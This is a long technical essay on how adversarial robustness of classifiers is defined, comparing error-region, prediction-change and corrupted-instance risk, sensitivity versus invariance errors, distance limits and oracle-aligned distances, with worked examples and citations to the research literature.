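**Error region.** The attacker needs a string that starts with 11 and has at least one 0 in bits 3 to 10. Setting bits 1 and 2 to 1 takes one flip on average. In one string out of 256, bits 3 to 10 are all 1, and the attacker must also flip one of them. The average total is 1 + 1/256, or about 1.004 flips.

The two larger numbers don't measure what a robustness score should. An attacker who flips every zero among the ten bits gets a string of ten ones, which the model correctly labels 1. So for all but one of the 1,024 strings, the 5.001 counts the flips needed to reach an input that the model gets right.

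If the model is instead the true rule itself, an attacker under the prediction-change definition must flip every zero in bits 1 and 2, or flip one of those bits if both are already 1. The two bits contain one zero on average, and both are 1 in a quarter of strings, so the robustness is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 flips. The corrupted-instance definition also gives 1.25, because the model is always right at x. Under the error-region definition, the robustness is infinite because the model is never wrong.

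Measured by prediction change, a model that is wrong about a quarter of all strings is therefore four times as robust as a perfect one. The perfect model scores badly because the true label changes after 1.25 flips on average, and a model that is always right has to change its answer whenever the label changes. A model can score higher only if its answer stays the same through some of those changes. A model that returns 0 for every string never changes its answer, so its robustness is infinite.

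Diochnos and colleagues found the same gap in models that are almost never wrong as in a model that is wrong a quarter of the time. They used strings of 100 bits and an algorithm called FIND-S, which starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1 and drops a requirement whenever a training string labelled 1 violates it. When the true rule requires 20 or more bits to be 1, fewer than one string in a million has the label 1. The 7,232 training strings almost never include one, so the algorithm keeps all 100 requirements. The model is then wrong on fewer than one string in a million. Its robustness is about 50 bit flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but only about 10 under the error-region definition when the rule has 20 bits.

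The experiments also included an algorithm that produces short rules. With that algorithm, the three measures nearly coincided for true rules of 20 bits or more. In this setting, the measures differ widely when the model requires many more bits than the true rule does.

### Choosing a definition

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. It is the only one of the three under which a successful attack always produces a mistake, and the only one under which a perfect model is always perfectly robust. They accept the other two only as approximations to it.

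In practice O(x′) is usually unavailable, so Wang, Webb and Rainforth choose the corrupted-instance definition. Liu presents all three definitions but leaves error region out of the analysis, calling the other two more natural. The corrupted-instance definition also needs only labelled examples, so it still makes sense when no rule assigns a true label to every possible input. The error-region definition needs an oracle that labels every point in the ball, including inputs that people can't place in any class.

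In practice, however, the two definitions differ less than they seem to. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point out that for inputs made of real numbers it is unclear how to compute either risk exactly, even for someone who can look up any true label, because a ball contains infinitely many points. Researchers have to search for bad points under both definitions, but the error-region definition also requires them to label the points they find.

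For some tasks, the corrupted-instance label is the right target rather than an approximation. Wang, Webb and Rainforth consider a self-driving car with an imperfect sensor and a hospital scanner that adds noise. If noise makes a scan of a diseased organ look healthy, the patient is still ill, so the prediction should match the label the clean scan would have had. Similarly, a postal machine reading a smudged 3 that now looks like a 5 should send the letter where the writer intended. But if the question is what the altered picture shows, the label has to be O(x′), and a corrupted-instance score is an estimate whose quality depends on whether anyone has checked the labels inside the ball.

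### Exact in the ball and constant in the ball

Learning theorists, who study how much data a learner needs, use other names for this distinction. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call error-region risk "exact in the ball", because the model must match the true rule at every point of the ball. They call corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because the model must give every point of the ball the original input's true label.

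They favour the exact version, partly because of the parity rule, which labels an input by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so if an attacker may flip even one bit, the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% when measured against itself.

The two-bit rule from the worked example behaves in a similar way. These are the scores of three models when the attacker may flip one bit:

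| Model | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball | Suggala et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Requires bits 1 to 10 | 24.9% | 1.1% | 25.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| The true rule | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The model that ignores its input has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk of the three. Gourdeau proves that, for every rule of this type, always returning 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball risk than the true rule when the bits are random and the adversary can flip one. The table also shows that constant-in-the-ball risk can be far above or far below exact-in-the-ball risk, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact risk.

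Suggala and colleagues' measure also gives the input-blind model a perfect 0%, because a prediction that never changes can't change wrongly. When they train a model, they add ordinary error to this measure, and the sum does distinguish the first model from the third. But for the input-blind model, the sum counts only the 25% of strings that the model gets wrong before any flip. The exact measure also counts the 50% that are one flip away from a mistake.

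The choice of definition changes which theorems hold. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for any model that is wrong about 1% of random strings of length n, an attacker can raise the error rate to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to many other distributions in which almost every point lies close to any set of substantial size, and therefore close to the error region. They also proved a version for prediction change, which applies to any model whose answers aren't nearly all the same. A perfect model can meet that description, so the prediction-change version on its own says nothing about mistakes. (None of these results covers the distributions that produce photographs.)

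Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues showed that no learner can guarantee low exact-in-the-ball risk for every distribution from a reasonable number of random labelled examples, even against an attacker who flips a single bit. The only exceptions are trivial problems in which at most two rules are possible and they disagree everywhere. For example, suppose the true rule is either "bit 1" or "bit 2", and the two bits are equal in all the data. The learner can't tell which rule is true from any number of examples. But flipping one bit makes the rules disagree, so any model has a risk of at least 50% against one of them.

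Gourdeau describes guarantees for constant-in-the-ball risk, from Montasser and colleagues (2019), that hold for any distribution. She explains that they rely on "inflating" the training set, which means giving every point in the ball around an example that example's label. Adversarial training copies labels in the same way. The learner isn't given the true labels of these other points, so it assumes them, and the guarantees apply to the true rule only to the extent that the copied labels are correct.

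If exact-in-the-ball learning lacks information, the learner can ask for more labels. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau et al., 2022) studies two kinds of question a learner might ask. In the first, the learner asks for the true label of a single point near the training examples. This doesn't help much in general, because for rules like those above, the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. In the second, which human labellers can't answer, the learner asks whether the model is right throughout a ball and receives a counterexample if it isn't. This makes learning possible for many kinds of rule, provided the ball is as large as the attacker's.

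Much recent theory still uses the constant-in-the-ball definition. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) relaxes Montasser and colleagues' version by comparing the learner with the model that does best against a somewhat stronger attacker. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) defines a model's robust error using a list of permitted changes to each input and a distribution of labelled examples. Neither the list nor the distribution has to include a true label for a changed input.

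## Why one mistake is both a sensitivity error and an invariance error

The 3 that became a 5 isn't an adversarial example under the usual definition, because the model still classifies it as a 3. But if we compare the altered image with a handwritten 5 that the model classifies correctly, the true label stays the same while the model's output changes from 5 to 3. This fits the usual definition, except that the two images may be too far apart to meet its distance limit. Both comparisons involve the same misclassified image and differ only in the starting image.

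### Mirror-image definitions

Both errors involve a reference input r, which the model classifies correctly (f(r) = O(r)), and a second input x.

| | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity error | f(x) ≠ f(r) | O(x) = O(r) |
| Invariance error | f(x) = f(r) | O(x) ≠ O(r) |

Swapping f and O turns each row into the other and leaves the condition on the reference unchanged. If we judged the oracle's answers against the model's, every sensitivity error would become an invariance error.

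In both rows, the model mislabels x. The model and the oracle give r the same label. In a sensitivity error, only the model's label changes from r to x, and in an invariance error, only the oracle's label changes.

In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) write f₁ for the classifier and f₂ for the oracle, and their two definitions differ only in which function's output changes. They call an attack that causes sensitivity errors Type II and one that causes invariance errors Type I. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call language models that make these errors "fickle" and "obstinate". When the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, a fickle model changes its answer after a rewording that preserves the meaning, and an obstinate model keeps its answer after a rewording that changes the meaning.

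### One wrong input and two reference inputs

The observation that both errors can occur on the same input comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Its Definition 2 covers perturbation-based adversarial examples, which an algorithm makes from an input x so that the prediction changes and the new prediction is wrong. A limit on the distance from x is optional. Definition 3 covers invariance-based adversarial examples, where the true label changes but the network's output doesn't. Definition 4 calls an alteration "semantic" if it changes the true label and "nuisance" if it doesn't.

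They then write one input x* in two ways, which are equations 3 and 4 of the paper (with f and O for their D and o):

x* = x₁ + Δx₁,  f(x*) ≠ f(x₁),  O(x*) = O(x₁)

x* = x₂ + Δx₂,  f(x*) = f(x₂),  O(x*) ≠ O(x₂)

The alteration Δx₁ is a nuisance that should not have changed the model's output, and Δx₂ is a semantic change that should have changed it. Both alterations lead to x*. The paper describes the "key difference" as "the change of reference".

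The argument takes three steps:

1. At some input x*, the model returns a and the oracle returns b.
2. Take any b that the model classifies correctly. Between it and x*, the true label stays b and the prediction changes from b to a. This is a sensitivity error.
3. Take any a that the model classifies correctly. Between it and x*, the prediction stays a and the true label changes from a to b. This is an invariance error.

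In the terms used to score medical tests, a model that calls a 5 a 3 has missed a 5 and also raised a false alarm for 3. Tang and colleagues took their names from this distinction, calling a miss a Type II error and a false alarm a Type I error, each defined relative to the reference's class.

The two equations leave out the condition that the model classifies x₁ and x₂ correctly. Without it, x* need not be a mistake. Suppose a model misclassifies one 3 as a 5 and one 5 as a 3, but classifies another 3 correctly. This last input has the same label as the misclassified 3 but a different prediction, and the same prediction as the misclassified 5 but a different label. Both equations therefore hold for an input that the model classifies correctly. The definitions above need the "correctly classified" clause for this reason, although papers often leave it unstated.

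With more than two classes, a mistake can also be neither kind of error relative to some references. Suppose people read an altered digit as a 5 and the model classifies it as an 8. This is a sensitivity error relative to a correctly classified 5, and an invariance error relative to a correctly classified 8. It is neither relative to a correctly classified 3, because the label has changed to 5 and the prediction to 8. For any misclassified digit, correctly classified references from one class give a sensitivity error, those from another give an invariance error, and those from the other eight give neither.

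*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found paths between pairs of photographs that people would consider extremely different, with the vision model about equally confident in its answer along the whole path. The last picture on such a path is an invariance error relative to the first. It is also a sensitivity error relative to any other picture of its own class that the model classifies correctly.

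With the change of reference, a misclassified image counts as adversarial relative to a correctly classified neighbour with the same true label, which also settles the ambiguity that Mu and Lim left.

### Equivalence without a distance limit

Steps 2 and 3 work for every wrong input, provided that a correct example of each class exists somewhere and that no rule limits how far away it may be. So a model with no sensitivity errors has no wrong inputs, and neither does a model with no invariance errors. Conversely, a model that is never wrong can't have an error of either kind. For inputs that belong to one of the task's classes, three statements are therefore equivalent:

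- The model has no sensitivity errors.
- The model has no invariance errors.
- The model agrees with the oracle everywhere.

Removing every sensitivity error would also remove every invariance error, and vice versa. Doing either would mean solving the task completely, so this symmetry concerns the definitions and does not provide a training method.

Among inputs that have a class, both errors therefore pick out the error region, which is defined without a reference. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) reach the same set from psychology in *Controversial stimuli*. They call an image controversial if two models classify it differently, and describe an adversarial example as an image that is controversial between a model and an oracle. Such a disagreement has a direction only when somebody picks a starting image and asks what changed.

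Maximum differentiation competition, an older method that Golan and colleagues cite, alters an image to raise or lower one model's response while holding a second model's response fixed, and then swaps the models' roles. If a person replaced one of the models, one half of the experiment would search for sensitivity errors and the other half for invariance errors.

Jacobsen and colleagues conceded in 2018 that adversarial examples with no restriction are "hard to formalize beyond testing error". The equivalence explains why, because once any correctly classified image can serve as the reference, the two definitions together require only that the model be wrong at x.

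### A line from 0 to 10

Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 10. The oracle labels numbers below 5 as A and numbers above 5 as B. The model switches from A to B at 6 instead, so it is wrong only between 5 and 6, where it predicts A and the oracle's label is B.

Take the input 5.5.

- From 6.2, which both label B, the true label stays B and the prediction changes to A. The input 5.5 is a sensitivity error.
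- From 4.9, which both label A, the prediction stays A and the true label changes to B. The input 5.5 is an invariance error.

Moving the model's boundary from 6 to 5 repairs both errors at once, because there was only ever one misplaced boundary.

Sensitivity and invariance errors involve the same misclassified inputs, but one kind of pair can be more common than the other. Suppose we draw a reference and a second input independently and uniformly from the line. The second input falls in the error region with probability 0.1. For a sensitivity error, the reference must lie between 6 and 10, which has probability 0.4, so such pairs have probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. For an invariance error, the reference must lie between 0 and 5, so those pairs have probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Both inputs fall in the error region with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and those pairs count as neither.

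With two classes, the two probabilities always add up to e(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. How the total divides depends on how common the correct references of each class are. For example, suppose a screening model for a disease that 2% of patients have misses half of the ill patients and raises no false alarms. A missed patient forms an invariance pair with each correctly classified healthy patient and a sensitivity pair with each correctly classified ill patient. These two groups are 98% and 1% of all patients, so there are 98 times as many invariance pairs as sensitivity pairs. The ratio reflects how rare the disease is and doesn't show that the model is mainly "too invariant", since every missed patient belongs to pairs of both kinds.

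### When correct references are missing

The equivalence needs a correct example of every class involved, and some models don't provide one.

Tang et al. and Jacobsen et al. (2019) both consider a classifier that returns the same label for every input. If a digit classifier always outputs 3, the only references it classifies correctly are genuine 3s, and every other digit is an invariance error relative to them. The classifier makes no sensitivity errors because its prediction never changes, but it is wrong 90% of the time if the ten digits are equally common.

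Under the swap, this case becomes one in which the oracle never changes its answer and only sensitivity errors can occur. In a norm ball where the label-preservation assumption holds, the oracle gives every input the same label, so a correctly classified centre can have sensitivity errors around it but no invariance errors. If the model's prediction is instead certified to be constant throughout a ball, only invariance errors can remain there.

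A model can be wrong about every digit and still have neither kind of error. Suppose it groups the digits perfectly but labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with every 9 labeled 0. Both kinds of error require a reference input that the model classifies correctly, and here there is none. Dropping that requirement wouldn't expose the mistakes, because the model's answer changes exactly when the true label changes. Comparing pairs of inputs can show whether the model groups them as the oracle does, but not whether it gives the groups the right labels.

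Having some correctly classified references isn't enough either. A model could label every 3 as a 5 and every 5 as a 3, but get the other eight digits right. Calling its mistake on a 3 a sensitivity error requires a correctly classified 3, and calling it an invariance error requires a correctly classified 5. The model gets no 3 or 5 right, so it passes both tests with 80% accuracy. This matters little in practice, because one labelled picture per class would reveal the swap, and any trained classifier worth attacking gets examples of every class right.

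*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by comparing both f(x) and O(x) with y, the true label of the starting image. A perturbation-based example has f(x) ≠ y and O(x) = y, and an invariance-based one has f(x) = y and O(x) ≠ y. Swapping f and O still exchanges the two, and both still imply a mistake at x, whether or not the model was right about the starting image. Under these definitions, the model that renames every digit has errors of both kinds. The drawback is that an unaltered image that the model misclassifies counts as a perturbation-based error relative to itself.

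### Inputs without a class

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) assumes that every input has exactly one true label. An image of static has no true label, so neither definition covers it. It can't be a sensitivity error, because no correctly classified digit shares its label. It would be an invariance error if "no class" counted as a new label, but Tramèr and colleagues rule that out.

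Treating ⊥ as an eleventh class would give every input a true label, but it would break the symmetry between the two errors. If an ordinary classifier labels static as 3, that is an invariance error relative to any correctly classified 3. It is not a sensitivity error, because the classifier never outputs ⊥ and so there is no correctly classified ⊥ input to compare the static with. To restore the symmetry, the model would need a "none of these" output and would have to use it correctly on at least one input.

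Networks confidently assign a class to a great many images that look like static to people. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network passed that threshold, and estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the number fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust network. Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise to people, and recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only for a few classes in the most robust networks.

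Because the search starts at noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, it finds the parts of each region nearest to noise. The samples therefore aren't representative of the whole region, but they do prove that it contains noise, which is nearly all that Salvatore and colleagues' main argument needs. A region that fills almost every direction of image space lies close to any starting image, so a small step takes a photograph of a dog into the "cat" region and produces a sensitivity error. The same region also contains vast numbers of images that the network calls "cat" but people wouldn't. In the example on the line, the model's A region is also too big, and either kind of error can reveal this.

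### Missing and unnecessary features

Tang and colleagues anticipate the objection that each attack can replace the other. They grant that an ordinary small-perturbation attack on a correctly classified 8 could produce an 8 that the model reads as a 3. They answer that this "requires another example", whereas their definition of Type I starts from a given 3. That is true, but in giving this answer they concede that the mistake is the same, because the model reads an 8 as a 3 whichever digit the attacker started from.

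Their better argument is that Type I and Type II examples come from different defects in the model. They describe a task with three features. The oracle uses the first two, while the model uses the first and third and classifies all the training data correctly. Changing the third feature, which is unnecessary, produces a Type II example, and changing the second, which the model is missing, produces a Type I example.

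In a simple example, each input has three features, (u, v, w). The oracle returns B if u + v is positive, the model returns B if u + w is positive, and both otherwise return A. At (0, 1, −1), the oracle returns B and the model returns A. Relative to (0, 1, 1), which both label B, this is a sensitivity error, because only w has changed and the oracle doesn't use w. Relative to (0, −1, −1), which both label A, it is an invariance error, because only v has changed and the model ignores v. The model has both defects, but the choice of reference input determines which one the mistake shows.

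Whether a model is missing a feature or uses an unnecessary one also doesn't determine which kind of error it makes. Suppose the model uses only u. It classifies the input with u = −1 and v = 2 as A, but the true label is B. If we start from u = 1 and v = 2, which the model correctly classifies as B, the label has stayed the same and the prediction has changed. This is a sensitivity error, even though the model's only fault is a missing feature. The distinction between missing and unnecessary features is useful for repairing a model, but it is not the same as the distinction between the two errors.

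Tang and colleagues also report that most of their Type I images got past detectors built for Type II attacks, and that defences against one type didn't protect against the other. This result is useful to a defender, but it is weak evidence that the mistakes differ in kind, because the two types of image were made differently. Their generator redraws the digit or face, while a small-perturbation attack adds something close to noise, so a detector built to find noise will miss a clean drawing whatever mistake the drawing causes.

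In a task with two spheres, a choice of reference point can easily look like a difference between kinds of error. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier must identify which. Tang and colleagues trained a network on spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0 in 100 dimensions, with an error rate below 1 in 10,000. The network had only 90 internal units, so it ignored ten directions. They call it hard to make a Type II example for this network but easy to make a Type I example by moving a point from the inner sphere outwards in the ten ignored directions. The result is an outer point that the network still classifies as inner. But the network classifies nearly all outer points correctly, and relative to any of those, the new point is a Type II example. The difficulty must lie in finding the new point from a correctly classified outer point, or in the distance between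 them.

In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues ran both attacks on a similar classifier, which separates spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions but ignores ten of those dimensions. It labels a point "outer" if the point's length in the other 490 dimensions passes a threshold. No inner point can pass the threshold, so the only possible mistake is to call an outer point "inner". A sensitivity attack therefore works only from the outer sphere, by shifting length into the ignored dimensions. An invariance attack works only from the inner sphere, where a typical point has a length of about 0.14 in the ignored dimensions. Raising that to about 0.84 puts the point on the outer sphere without changing its position in the other 490 dimensions.

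Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a full account of the model's failures requires both attacks. This is true if the attacker has data from only one of the spheres or can move points only a short distance. But an attacker with correctly classified points from both spheres and no limit on distance could in principle find every mistake the classifier makes using either attack.

### Distance limits

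Tramèr and colleagues put a limit into both definitions. Each starts from a correctly classified x drawn from the data.

| | Prediction | True label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition 1, sensitivity adversarial example | f(x*) ≠ f(x) | No condition | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Definition 2, invariance adversarial example | f(x*) = f(x) | O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥ | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |

Definition 2 includes the limit because the attack would be trivial without it. Given a picture of an 8, the attacker could use any ordinary digit that the model misreads as an 8, which is the change of reference again. A model with 99% accuracy on MNIST misclassifies about 100 of the 10,000 test digits. Each of those would count as a successful invariance attack on every correctly classified image of the digit the model mistakes it for, or roughly a thousand images. Researchers would learn nothing from these attacks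 beyond the clean error rate.

The limit makes the attack worth studying and ends the equivalence, because a wrong input now counts only if a correct reference lies within reach. On the line from 0 to 10, the model's mistakes between 5 and 6 divide up as follows:

| Distance limit | Invariance error only | Both | Sensitivity error only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 to 5.3 | None | 5.7 to 6 | 5.3 to 5.7 |
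| 0.5 | 5 to 5.5 | None | 5.5 to 6 | None |
| 0.7 | 5 to 5.3 | 5.3 to 5.7 | 5.7 to 6 | None |
| 1 | None | 5 to 6 | None | None |

With a limit of 0.3, no wrong input is an error of both kinds, and 40% of wrong inputs are errors of neither kind. The input 5.5, for example, is still wrong, but it is too far from any number that the model gets right to count as either kind. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues doubted whether perturbation-based and invariance-based examples together cover every possible attack. With a distance limit they don't, because they leave out the middle of this interval.

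Definition 1 also places no condition on the true label of x*. It relies on the label-preservation assumption. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if this assumption holds at ε, invariance adversarial examples exist only at larger distances, so the two failures are well separated. If the assumption fails, Definition 1 also counts cases where the model is right to change its answer, so it isn't the mirror image of Definition 2.

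That missing condition helps explain why reducing measured sensitivity errors can increase invariance errors, even though the two are the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues found, on two language tasks, that standard adversarial training against fickle examples may leave a model more vulnerable to obstinate ones, and Tramèr and colleagues found a similar trade-off on digits. In the earlier example of the line, suppose a perfect model has its boundary at 5, a training input is at 4.9 and the limit is 0.3. The model correctly changes its answer at 5.1, but Definition 1 counts this as an adversarial example. Training the model to remove it reduces the measured errors but pushes the boundary to 5.2 or beyond, which makes 5.1 an invariance error relative to 4.9. If the boundary stops at 5.2, then 5.1 is also a sensitivity error relative to 5.3, though a test that starts only from 4.9 would miss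 it.

### The cost of the search

The swap also lets us predict what an attacker needs to query. An attacker looking for sensitivity errors needs to query only the model if the oracle's label is safe to assume. The reverse holds for invariance errors, where the attacker needs only the oracle if the model's answer is safe to assume. Tramèr and colleagues' attack matches this prediction, since it searches for the smallest alteration that changes what people see, without querying the model.

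The two errors are logically symmetric, but invariance errors are much harder to produce. A program can query a neural network thousands of times a second and compute which pixels to change to alter its answer, but nobody can compute this for a human judge. Tramèr and colleagues' program took minutes per digit, mostly to align the digit with the nearest training image of another class, and a person with an image editor did better. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) identifies the same difficulty for any attack without a distance limit, since the test set's labels no longer determine whether a prediction is wrong. It instead uses a generative model, a network that produces new images of a requested class, and takes the requested class as the label, which is therefore only as reliable as the generator.

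Rauter and colleagues tested how bad labels affect a classifier's accuracy. They made 500 altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program and retrained a classifier on them, once with labels supplied by the algorithm and once with the most common answer from ten people. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% with the algorithm's labels, but only to 95.0% with the human labels. For sensitivity attacks, they instead generated 1,000 new examples in every round of training and reused the existing labels.

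Another way to reduce human labelling is to choose alterations whose effect on the right answer is known beforehand. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave programming tasks to six language models that were then at the frontier, and made tiny edits to the instructions. One edit flipped a single quantifier, which changed the task. They ran the models' code against the tests for the original task, so code that still passed did not reflect the edit. Only 54% of the answers changed in response to the flip. This method needs no human labellers, but it shows only that an answer changed, because code that fails the old tests may either solve the new task or be broken.

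Golan and colleagues used a second model in place of the oracle during the search. Starting from noise, they adjusted an image until one model confidently classified it as, for example, a 7 and not a 3, and another classified it as a 3 and not a 7. The two models can't both be right, whatever the true label is, so people need to judge only the finished images. They selected 720 such images using nine digit classifiers and showed them to 30 people. When both models were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to map images to labels, the images tended to be meaningless, and the judgements counted against both models. When one was a generative classifier, which learns what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people agreed with the generative model. The method can't find mistakes that both models share.

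### Errors inside the network

Everything so far compares final labels. In both papers, Jacobsen and colleagues define the network's output more broadly, so it can mean the final label, the class scores, or the activity of any internal layer. A person supplies a label but has no corresponding layer to compare, so f and O are no longer interchangeable.

If two inputs with different true labels produce exactly the same activity in some layer, everything after that layer is also the same, including the prediction. An invariance error in an internal layer is therefore always an invariance error in the final label. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network can give two inputs the same label even when their internal activity differs. For example, invertible networks are built so that no two inputs share the same activity before the final step. They have no invariance errors in those layers but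 can still misclassify images.

For sensitivity, the relation is reversed. Under the 2019 definition, a sensitivity error occurs whenever a layer's activity changes by more than a chosen amount δ while the true label stays the same. The activity can change that much without changing the prediction, so even a classifier that is never wrong can have sensitivity errors, though it can't have invariance errors in any layer.

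Jacobsen and colleagues use a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix to illustrate that sensitivity and invariance are independent. The layer's sensitivity depends on the direction that the matrix stretches most, and its invariance depends on the directions that the matrix shrinks most or maps to zero. A layer that multiplies one pixel by 10 and another by 0 is highly sensitive to the first pixel and completely invariant to the second, and an engineer could change either number without changing the other.

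Researchers can look for both effects in a single unit of a network. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) does this for 77 output units of a robust image classifier, starting from the picture that activates each unit most. The same procedure either "stretches" the picture away from the original in pixel terms, to find large changes that barely affect the unit's response, or "squeezes" the pixel difference, to find small changes that disrupt it. Pixel distance replaces the oracle here, so a stretched picture shows an invariance of the unit, but a person still has to look at the picture to judge whether that invariance is an error.

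The choice of layer also explains why the 2018 definition did not need a distance limit. Finding an input of another class that matches a whole layer's activity is hard at any distance. Tramèr and colleagues needed the limit because they consider only the final label, which any misclassified digit in the test set can match.

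## Why no fixed radius keeps the true label unchanged for every input

A distance limit separates sensitivity errors from invariance errors only if the true label stays the same everywhere inside it. How much room there is depends on the input. For an input x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation:

ε*(x)  =  min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

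ε*(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input of another class, ignoring inputs that belong to no class. For the 3 that became a 5, ε*(x) is at most 20 in L0 distance.

On the line from 0 to 10, where the true label changes at 5, the input 1 has an ε* of 4 and the input 4.8 has an ε* of 0.2. A radius of 1 is only a quarter of ε* for the input 1, but it is five times ε* for 4.8, so it reaches inputs with a different true label.

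Images have borderline cases too. Suppose someone turns a 784-pixel image of a 3 into a 5 by changing one pixel by one brightness level at a time. This takes at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps. The oracle labels the first image 3 and the last image 5, so its label must change at some step. That step changes one pixel by one level, which is the smallest change the file can record. So for any radius large enough to allow a change, there is some input whose true label changes within that radius.

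The oracle may assign no label to some images between a 3 and a 5. If such images always separate the two classes, a small enough ball around a 3 never reaches a 5. The argument also rules out only a radius that works for all possible images. Borderline images may be so rare that some radius keeps the true label unchanged for every image in a test set.

### Misaligned distances

Choosing a separate radius for each input doesn't fully solve the problem, because pixel distance also ranks changes in the wrong order. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, seen from any input x, every input with the same true label is closer than every input with a different one:

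dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)  whenever  O(x₁) = O(x)  and  O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Pixel distance tracks changes in the true label poorly. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, and replaced the bird with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. They expect the same problem in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

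Suppose a researcher has to choose a radius for the goldfinch. If the radius is below 19, the test omits slightly larger noise that nobody would notice, so a model can misclassify the noisy goldfinch without lowering its score. If the radius is 20, a model can get a perfect score only by calling the pineapple a goldfinch. In general, a radius up to ε*(x) leaves some possible sensitivity errors untested, and with a larger radius, a model can get a perfect score only by making invariance errors.

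*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* gives a similar example with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each changed the picture by an L∞ distance of 240/255, nearly the maximum, and it still showed a rose hip. A fourth change of the same size turned it into a picture of another class, so no L∞ radius includes the three harmless changes and excludes the fourth.

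### A perfectly aligned distance would solve the task

One might hope to find a better distance. Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a distance is aligned with the oracle, and collect one labelled example of each class.
2. Take any new input x that belongs to one of the classes. Exactly one of the examples shares its true label.
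3. By alignment, that example is closer to x than all the others are.
4. The label of the closest example is therefore the true label of x.

With an aligned distance, we could classify any handwritten digit correctly by computing its distance to ten labelled images, one of each digit. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels. (A true distance can't be 0 between different images, but adding a small multiple of the pixel distance fixes this.) A ball of suitable radius around a 3 then contains every possible 3 and nothing else, so measuring robust accuracy there would mean checking the model on every possible 3, which is the original classification task.

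The lemma assumes perfect alignment, but the same argument roughly extends to a distance that is nearly aligned. Suppose that, for randomly chosen inputs, the distance ranks an input of any given wrong class ahead of one of the right class 1% of the time. With ten classes, the nearest-example rule can pick any of nine wrong classes, so its error rate is at most 9%. A distance that ranks ordinary images well is therefore about as hard to build as a good classifier of ordinary images, which engineers can already build. The difficulty is in building a distance that also ranks altered images well, because good classifiers fail on those images.

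A robustness test also needs much less than alignment. It only needs every input in a small ball around a given 3 to be a 3, whereas alignment requires every possible 3 to be closer to the given 3 than any 5 is. Lemma 4 shows that a simple formula is unlikely to measure similarity perfectly, but not that every small ball contains a change of label.

### Class boundaries and continuous distances

A continuous distance is also misaligned at some input whenever every input has a class, there are at least two classes, and the input space is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces. The set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is connected. In such a space, some input b lies on a boundary between classes, with inputs of another class arbitrarily close to it. Because the distance is continuous, it shrinks to zero as those inputs approach b. Any other input with b's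 label is at some positive distance from b, so some differently labelled input is closer.

A better distance measure cannot remove this misalignment, but it can limit the misalignment to pictures that people also find borderline. That would be a large improvement over L2 distance, which fails on a clear photograph of a goldfinch.

The best-known candidates are neural networks trained to measure similarity. DreamSim, for example, was trained on a large set of human similarity judgements. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* reports that the distances these networks compute are all vulnerable to adversarial attacks themselves.

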